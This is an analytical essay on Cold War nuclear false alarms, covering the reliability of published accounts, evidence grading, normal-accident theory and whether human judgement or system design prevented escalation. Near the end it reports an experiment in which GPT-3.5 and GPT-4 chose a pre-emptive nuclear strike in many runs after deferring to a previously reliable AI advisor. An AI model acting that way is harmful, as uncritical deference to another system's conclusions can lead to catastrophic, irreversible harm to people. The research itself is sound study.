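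The 99.9 per cent figure may have a similar origin. Never Was presents it as the meaning of level five, and Wright gives no source for it. The closest figure in Ray's history is the 99 per cent chance that a finished BMEWS site, with both kinds of radar, would detect a missile raid. Someone could easily have confused this with the chance that an alarm is real, though there's no proof that anyone did.

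Barasch's version has the most errors. He calls the Greenland radar "White Alice", which was a communications network in Alaska, and puts the moon 250,000 nautical miles away, farther than it ever gets. He says the crews scrambled under an alert code beginning with "Cocoa", but according to Phillips's Plattsburgh reader, Cocoa meant that bombers waited on the runway with their engines running. The 20 minutes of confusion he reports does match the gap Ray gives between the two radar beams, so the figure may be genuine but have changed meaning in the retelling.

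Commonplace Facts similarly mixes good and bad information. It says BMEWS went live on 5 October, which is four days too late, and it has Air Marshal Slemon deciding whether to start a nuclear war, though that decision belonged to the president. But it says the computer placed the missiles about 3,500 kilometres away. That figure is possible given Thule's pulse timing and would be an odd one for a storyteller to invent, so it may come from somebody who was there.

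The best place to look for that person is probably John Hubbell's 1961 *Reader's Digest* article about the alarm, published when the officers were easy to find. The version in Amerikai Magyar Szó came from an essay by Hagan, a Harvard teaching fellow who was unlikely to have known about the conversation first-hand. Hubbell may have been his source. If so, the many later versions of Slemon's question would still be one piece of evidence.

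### Wrong dates and a disputed launch order

NTI's *Russian President alerted of a nuclear missile heading toward Russian soil*, a short page from an American non-profit, dates the Norwegian rocket to 25 June 1995 instead of 25 January. It also attributes Norway's notice of the launch to the United States.

Better sources contain mistakes too. Phillips says that on 2 November 1962 the CIA received a false warning of a Soviet attack, through a code it had given to its agent Oleg Penkovsky. The date in the Chatham House table is 22 November. Phillips dates Penkovsky's arrest to 22 October, so the table's date may be a mix of the two.

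Published accounts disagree about the date of the telephone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places it on 9 November 1979. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* places it on 3 June 1980 and says the caller reported 2,200 missiles.

The newspaper is probably right that the story belongs to the June alarm. Phillips puts the November alarm at 8:50 in the morning, when a US senator was visiting NORAD's headquarters, while the June alarm began at 2:25 a.m. The figure of 2,200 also fits June, because the faulty chip's stray 2s could have produced it on a four-digit display. An archive of declassified documents is normally a much better source than a newspaper round-up, but this one probably attached a true story to the wrong alarm.

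The story that missile crews on Okinawa received orders to launch in October 1962 has weaker support. It attracted wide attention in October 2015, when a MetaFilter thread discussed an article crediting a Captain Bassett with stopping the launch. The article relied mainly on one former airman's memory, and other veterans of the missile unit have disputed the story. A mistaken launch order should have left some trace in the units' logs, though these may be lost or still classified.

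### What gets left out

American incidents dominate the lists because the United States has released more records. The Future of Life Institute's *Accidental Nuclear War* acknowledges that its timeline covers only declassified American events. Just one of Phillips's 20 entries concerns a Russian warning system. Lewis and colleagues warn that the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea doesn't mean there were none.

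Governments have reasons to keep quiet, such as the wish to avoid embarrassment that Aghlani mentions in an article also called *Too Close for Comfort*. Phillips thinks individuals also hide mistakes to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation. Even official lists have gaps. In its summaries of nuclear weapons accidents, the Department of Defense says it normally neither confirms nor denies the presence of a weapon, and it names the locations of only two of the overseas accidents.

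People who want to abolish nuclear weapons or take them off alert have a motive to emphasize frightening incidents, because these help their case. Authors with a book to sell have the same motive. This affects which incidents they choose and which version of each they prefer, though it doesn't make their facts wrong.

Secrecy can't explain every omission. The Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979 led to a threat assessment conference and appeared in a public report a year later, but Phillips, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Chatham House all leave it out. It was probably not dramatic enough to be remembered, since no crews ran to their bombers. The National Security Archive has since published more records on it.

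### What counts as a near miss?

A near miss could be defined as any event that might have led to nuclear use if one or more further things had gone wrong. Almost every false alarm fits that definition, because enough further mistakes could have turned any of them into a war.

Chatham House's definition is narrower. Lewis and colleagues include cases in which the use of nuclear weapons "was contemplated and nearly occurred" through misjudgement or misperception. But they include June 1980, when there's little sign that anyone was close to using a weapon. Two years later, two of the same authors, Lewis and Aghlani (2016), published another list for the institute, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*. The total fell from 13 to 12 because of how the list was edited, so the change isn't evidence about the Cold War.

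The official term "Broken Arrow" doesn't settle which incidents belong on a list. In an interview with the National Security Archive, Schlosser says that official sources count 32 Broken Arrows between about 1950 and 1980, but that many close calls fall outside the definition. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A Rising Moon* applies the term too broadly. It defines a Broken Arrow as an event that results in the accidental launch, firing, detonation, theft or loss of a weapon, but includes the moon alarm, which led to none of these.

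Lists would be more useful if they recorded what else had to go wrong. The moon alarm could have led to an American attack only if NORAD had believed in missiles with no impact points and the president had ordered retaliation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, when a bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961, five of the six safety devices on one of its bombs failed, leaving one. Counting the remaining safeguards is crude, since one strong safeguard can be worth more than several weak ones, but it is more informative than calling both events close calls.

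### Grading the evidence

A reader can avoid many of these problems by grading each detail separately and leaving the story as a whole ungraded.

| Grade | Evidence for the detail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Records from the time and an independent source that agrees | The solar radio burst of May 1967 |
| B | Records from the time, or a careful account based on them | Alarm level five in October 1960 |
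| C | A named witness, or a news report from soon afterwards | Petrov's reasons for doubting the 1983 alarm |
| D | A disputed memory, a witness with a strong motive, or an early story with no source | The Okinawa launch order; Yeltsin's use of the briefcase |
| E | A late claim with no source, or sources that only repeat one another | The 99.9 per cent certainty |

A reader can find the grade by tracing the references back to the earliest account and asking how its author could have known what happened. Ten websites that cite the same fact sheet count as one source. A shared mistake is often a sign of copying. For example, Phillips's list and another Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung page both wrongly include a third BMEWS site in the 1961 blackout.

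Parts of the same story can get different grades. Khrushchev's presence in New York in October 1960 gets an A because he was attending a very public meeting of the United Nations, while Slemon's question about him gets a D.

The grade measures how well the evidence supports a claim, so a low grade doesn't mean the claim is false. Soviet incidents will rarely get above a C while the archives stay closed. Excluding everything below a B would leave an almost entirely American list, worsening the bias that uneven disclosure already causes.

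### Why a count is not a rate

The lists are good evidence that false alarms have many causes and that warning systems kept producing them for decades. Engineers can also use them to check whether a new system would handle past mistakes correctly. But dividing the number of entries by the number of years doesn't give the rate of false alarms.

Twelve of Phillips's 20 entries date from August to early November 1962. The Cuban crisis really was dangerous, but Sagan also searched its records unusually thoroughly. At least seven of the 20 were not false alarms, including a navigation error, two sets of military alerts in Europe and the bomber crash near Thule.

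NORAD's own counts for 1977 to 1983 show how much the lists leave out.

| Source | American warnings, 1977–83 |
|---|---|
| NORAD, conferences on possible threats | 999 |
| NORAD, threat assessment conferences | 6 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 3 |
| Phillips | 2 |
| Lewis and colleagues | 2 |

Using these lists to compare countries is riskier still. Suppose the United States had 40 serious false alarms and half became public, while the Soviet Union had 80 and one in twenty became public. A complete list of the public cases would have 20 American entries and four Soviet ones. The American system would seem to have produced five times as many false alarms as the Soviet one, when it had actually produced half as many.

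Phillips shows how small risks add up. If each of his 20 mishaps had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving them all was:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

He says this is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real risks. If historians found another 20 incidents and gave each the same 1 per cent risk, the chance of survival would fall to 67 per cent, although nothing about the past would have changed. If each of NORAD's 999 conferences had carried the same risk, the chance of survival would have been 1 in 23,000. The average risk per entry must therefore fall as a list includes more minor incidents, and no list provides the information needed to work out by how much.

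## Was it human judgement or system design that prevented escalation?

None of the known false alarms led to a nuclear launch, but writers disagree about why. Some give the credit to officers who doubted their instruments, and others to procedures that would have stopped a mistake anyway.

Judgement here means that a person departed from procedure or went beyond it. Design means a rule, a check or a physical limit that would have worked whoever was on duty. If the alarm would have ended the same way with a competent colleague who only followed the rules, the credit belongs to design. An officer working through a checklist therefore counts as design, even though he is making decisions.

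The table applies the test to the five main episodes. The evidence grades run from A (strongest) to E, as in the last section.

| Episode | What raised the alarm | What corrected it | Barriers still in place | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | The computer gave no impact points (design), and NORAD's staff gave this more weight than the alarm level (judgement) | Bombers would turn back without a "go" word; president's order | B for the missing impact points, D for Slemon's question |
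| Relay failure, 1961 | Dead lines to the radars and NORAD | The lines came back | Bombers still on the ground; two hours for checks after take-off; president's order | C |
| Tampa report, 1962 | A test tape and a passing satellite | No explosion at the predicted time (design) | President's order | B |
| Solar storm, 1967 | Radio noise that resembled jamming | NORAD's forecasters explained it (design) after the command post asked about the sun (judgement) | Bombers still on the ground; president's order | A for the sun, C for the bombers |
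| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A large rocket that the radar crew did not expect | Tracking showed it was heading for the Arctic (design) | Preliminary command, then a separate launch order | A for the flight, D for Yeltsin's briefcase |

Both system design and human judgement helped prevent escalation after the 1960 alarm. Engineers had built the computer to predict impacts, so anyone at NORAD could see that it had not predicted any. But the alarm was at its highest level, and the staff had to decide which reading to believe. Most officers would probably have made the same choice, so this is a fairly weak example of judgement.

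In 1967 any forecaster on duty would have known about the solar burst, but someone in the command post still had to think to ask one. No account mentions a rule that required them to ask.

In 1961 the lines recovered while SAC's officers were still looking for the fault, so neither judgement nor design corrected the error. General Power did show some restraint, since he sent the bombers only as far as the runways, although the Air Force's 1958 instruction may have allowed him to launch them.

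There is no good evidence in any of the five cases that someone prevented a disaster by breaking a rule. It may have happened without leaving a record, because an officer who ignored an order would have had good reason not to write it down.

### When people made things worse

The same test works for mistakes. If a competent replacement would have made the same one, the design was at fault.

Somebody in Moscow failed to pass on Norway's letter before the 1995 launch. But the letter had to go through two ministries to reach the radar crew, and there was apparently no check that it had arrived. A more careful official might have passed that letter on, but later letters could still have been lost in the same way.

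The Moorestown crew confused a test tape with a satellite in October 1962, but they had no second radar to consult and no notice of passing satellites. Many other crews would probably have made the same mistake.

In Sagan's account, both human judgement and system design played a part at Volk Field. Someone had wired the klaxon wrongly, and the pilots who started down the runway were following procedure when they responded to it. The person who drove out and stopped them was correcting the effect of that earlier human error.

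The Soviet radar commander who ran training data in January 1978 is the clearest case of individual fault, because he hadn't told his superiors what he was doing.

In these cases, credit for the rescues and blame for the errors don't divide neatly between people and machines. Lewis and colleagues point out that nuclear organisations often treat safety as a matter of culture and blame individuals when something goes wrong, which prevents them from learning about faults in their structure. Praising individuals could have the same effect if nobody then asks why the alarm got as far as it did.

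### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He was concerned with enterprises that can kill hundreds of people at once, according to *Book Review*, a summary for a university course. Two properties make such accidents "normal". The system is complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. It is also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another so quickly that operators have little time to intervene.

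Barrett describes an imaginary alarm that illustrates both. Russia has an unreliable radar and has lost a satellite, and it can't afford to fix either problem. The only satellite in position detects flares near the American missile fields. The flares could be missile launches, burning gas or sunlight on clouds. Then a piece of orbital debris destroys the satellite. Russian officers must quickly decide whether they have seen an attack followed by sabotage, although every event had an ordinary cause.

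An accident doesn't require a broken part. Chatham House quotes systems engineers who argue that safety can depend on interactions among components that have not failed. This fits the false alarms of 1960, 1967 and 1995, when the radars were working and the cause was outside them.

Lewis and colleagues also discuss the "epistemic accident", a term from the sociologist John Downer for an accident caused by a technical assumption that was reasonable but wrong. SAC's belief that its telephone lines were independent was close to this kind of assumption. The moon alarm is a poorer example because engineers already knew that radar could detect the moon.

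Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety*, extended Perrow's theory to nuclear forces and added organisational politics. Military units have goals that compete with safety, such as being ready to fight, and reasons to hide mistakes. Sagan tested the extended theory against high-reliability theory, which came from studies of organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Its supporters believe good management can make hazardous systems extremely safe.

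*High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate, reproduces Sagan's comparison of the theories. The table summarises four of the main disagreements and adds evidence from the false alarms.

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory | Evidence from the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do back-ups help? | Yes, they make up for unreliable parts | They add hidden links and false confidence | Duplicate lines failed together in 1961; a second radar could have helped in 1962 |
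| Who should decide? | People close to the problem | Complexity requires local freedom, but tight coupling requires central control | Radar crews could only report; SAC could act before NORAD had explained the data |
| Does practice help? | Yes, constant drills prepare people for emergencies | Nobody can rehearse an accident they haven't imagined | Drilled crews were ready in 12.5 minutes in 1961; a test tape caused the Tampa alarm |
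| Do organisations learn? | Yes, from accidents and near misses | Blame and secrecy distort the record | Engineers filtered out the moon within weeks; official reports left out the false alarms of October 1962 |

The evidence on whether the Air Force learned from false alarms is mixed. It was quick to correct a technical fault with an obvious cause, and it changed its rules on test launches within a day of the Titan scare in 1962. It did much worse at addressing the danger of running simulated attacks on live equipment, which caused another alarm 17 years later.

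Another criticism of high-reliability theory, made by Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, is that its conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. For nuclear forces, one difficulty is what "reliability" should mean, since carrying out alerts reliably gives no protection against false ones. In November 1961, SAC performed very reliably in response to an alert caused by a broken relay.

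*Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the early researchers did not know the histories of the organisations they studied, and so probably missed practices that no longer served a purpose. The 2019 essay asks whether the high-reliability organisation is "more chimera than reality".

The absence of accidental war is only weak evidence against Perrow and Sagan. In the four American episodes, the alarm mainly affected bombers, which crews could hold on the runway or turn back, so the system was loosely coupled at that point. Surviving the alarms of the 1960s therefore provides little evidence about how safe a false alarm is when missiles must launch within minutes.

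### The case for individuals

Lewis and colleagues make the strongest claim for judgement. They write that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", have prevented disaster several times. They distinguish trained judgement, in which an officer applies what he has learned, from prudent judgement, in which he recognises what he doesn't know and may disobey an order. Chatham House (2022) repeats that human judgement has frequently averted disaster, though it acknowledges the debate over which incidents were really close calls.

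Of the five episodes in the table, only the Norwegian rocket is among Lewis and colleagues' 13 cases. Their best examples come from 1983. They believe that Stanislav Petrov went against protocol when he reported the Soviet satellite alarm as false. But the 2022 paper also says it was his job to check the warning and give his superiors an assessment, which is what he did, so it's not clear that he broke a rule.

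The other example began with a military exercise rather than a sensor. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in Able Archer, and some Soviet forces raised their readiness. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. According to Chatham House, standard procedure required the two men to inform their superiors. This counts as judgement by the definition used here.

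It was also partly luck. Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the full scale of the Soviet alert. The American warning network had not properly distributed some of the intelligence, so a fault in the system may have helped him make the calmer choice.

### The case for procedures

Podvig thinks the decision not to rely on launch on warning was perhaps the most important protection on the Soviet side. In peacetime the launch equipment physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership had issued the preliminary command. The designers also aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision, but nobody could have measured whether they met that target.

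Some Russian officers hold a similar view. Dvorkin saw no danger in the 1995 alert, and the officers Litovkin interviewed saw no need for extraordinary action. Valery Yarynich, a retired missile forces colonel quoted by Chatham House, wrote that even the president could not launch a missile without the military crews. These men knew the system well, but they had spent their careers in it and had some reason to defend it.

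The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* takes the argument for design further. It credits nuclear command systems with a high level of safety in the past and recommends using only the most rigorous engineering methods on them. It also recommends prohibiting AI, because engineers cannot adequately assure its behaviour, and minimising software wherever more dependable hardware could do the job.

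Podvig thinks it also helped that Soviet officers distrusted their own equipment and expected a war to begin only after a long crisis. He accepts that nuclear command seems complex and tightly coupled enough to have normal accidents, and that operators can do only so much about them.

For the five main episodes, the case for system design is stronger than the case for human judgement. The procedures gave leaders time, gave the people reading the screens no power to attack and, in the American cases, relied on weapons that could turn back. But governments can change these procedures, and Podvig warns that a Russian move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

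### Who gets the credit?

Even with perfect records, it would be hard to divide the credit. Suppose an officer recognises nine false alarms in ten, and later checks stop nine in ten of any that reach them. Out of 100 false alarms:

| | Stopped by the officer | Stopped by later checks | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and checks | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Officer only | 90 | – | 10 |
| Checks only | – | 90 | 10 |

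The officer and the checks are equally valuable, because removing either has the same effect. With both in place, the officer stops ten times as many alarms as the checks do, but only because the alarms reach him first. This may partly explain why stories about false alarms tend to have a hero, while the checks behind him get little attention because the alarm never reached them.

A handful of successes also reveals very little about the danger. Suppose each of the five episodes had the same chance, *p*, of ending in a nuclear launch. The chance of getting through all five is (1 − *p*)⁵. If *p* were as high as 45 per cent, this would be:

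0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

So even with a risk that high, the world would have come through all five alarms about one time in 20. We would also expect this record if the risk had been one in a million. If one of the alarms had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the others, so survivors will tend to find a reassuring record. Lewis and colleagues accept that it will never be possible to measure exactly how close the world has come.

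We can't know whether an individual mattered without rerunning the alarm with someone else on duty. Petrov, for example, was filling in for a sick colleague, had an engineering background and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, according to Chatham House. His presence was therefore lucky, but his doubt came partly from his training and from working with a system he knew was faulty. Podvig thinks others would probably also have recognised the alarm as false.

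In the mid-1970s, all but one of the Soviet missile command centres ignored a mistaken alert order. This is the closest thing to a test of how different officers would respond to the same error. It suggests that scepticism was common among Soviet officers and did not depend on an unusual person being on duty, although the centres may have consulted one another.

### Is it enough to keep a human in the loop?

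Hill and Gerras (2026) recall American leaders' Cold War promise that people, not machines, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They ask whether a modern AI, programmed to minimise human risk, might make more compassionate decisions than a human leader. Compassion would not help much with a false alarm, since a well-meaning decision-maker can still act on bad data.

People were involved in the decisions in all five episodes. They corrected some of the errors, but they also sent bombers to the runways in 1961 and reported a missile heading for Tampa in 1962. A person can catch a machine's mistake only with enough time to check it and some information that the machine has not already interpreted. SAC had neither in 1961, but NORAD's officers had both in 1967 because they could ask forecasters who were receiving reports from solar observatories.

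The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that mental shortcuts are especially dangerous in a crisis, and that AI decision aids add to the problem. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI can move parts of human judgement into the system. An officer might then have the final say over a conclusion without having seen important steps in the reasoning behind it.

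The experiment that most closely resembles a nuclear alarm is Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, which gave 113 people a series of imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They had one minute and 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive strike. Some also received a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the "AI" gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

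| Group | Chose to launch |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

Reliable advice more than tripled the launch rate, and a single earlier mistake removed the effect. But the percentages are consistent with launches by 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, so the result depends on about eight people's choices. Two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, who might have been just as persuasive.

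Tao also gave the crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither model launched in the last crisis when it had no AI advice, but with advice from the previously reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent. Although both models are now long out of date, the result is still a reason to be careful about using one AI to check another, especially if the second receives the first one's conclusions.

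Newer experiments with military participants are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone both to automation bias and to algorithm aversion, the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice too readily. Their training may explain the difference, but the study could not prove this.

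*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants tended to distrust the AI, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. They distrusted it less when it explained its advice.

These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers will automatically obey a machine, but they don't settle the matter for early warning, because neither experiment involved a nuclear attack that might land within minutes. Distrust that helps during a false alarm would be harmful during a real one. A convincing explanation for a false alarm could also remove the doubt that would have kept people from acting on it.

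People can also err by overruling a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports Podvig's argument that a better warning system can make its operators too willing to trust it.

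Tao's result suggests that letting operators see a warning system fail badly during training could keep them alert without making the system itself less reliable. The training would have to include convincing false attacks. Simulated data had already set off real alarms in 1962, 1978 and 1979, so the drills would need to run on equipment with no connection to a live command post.
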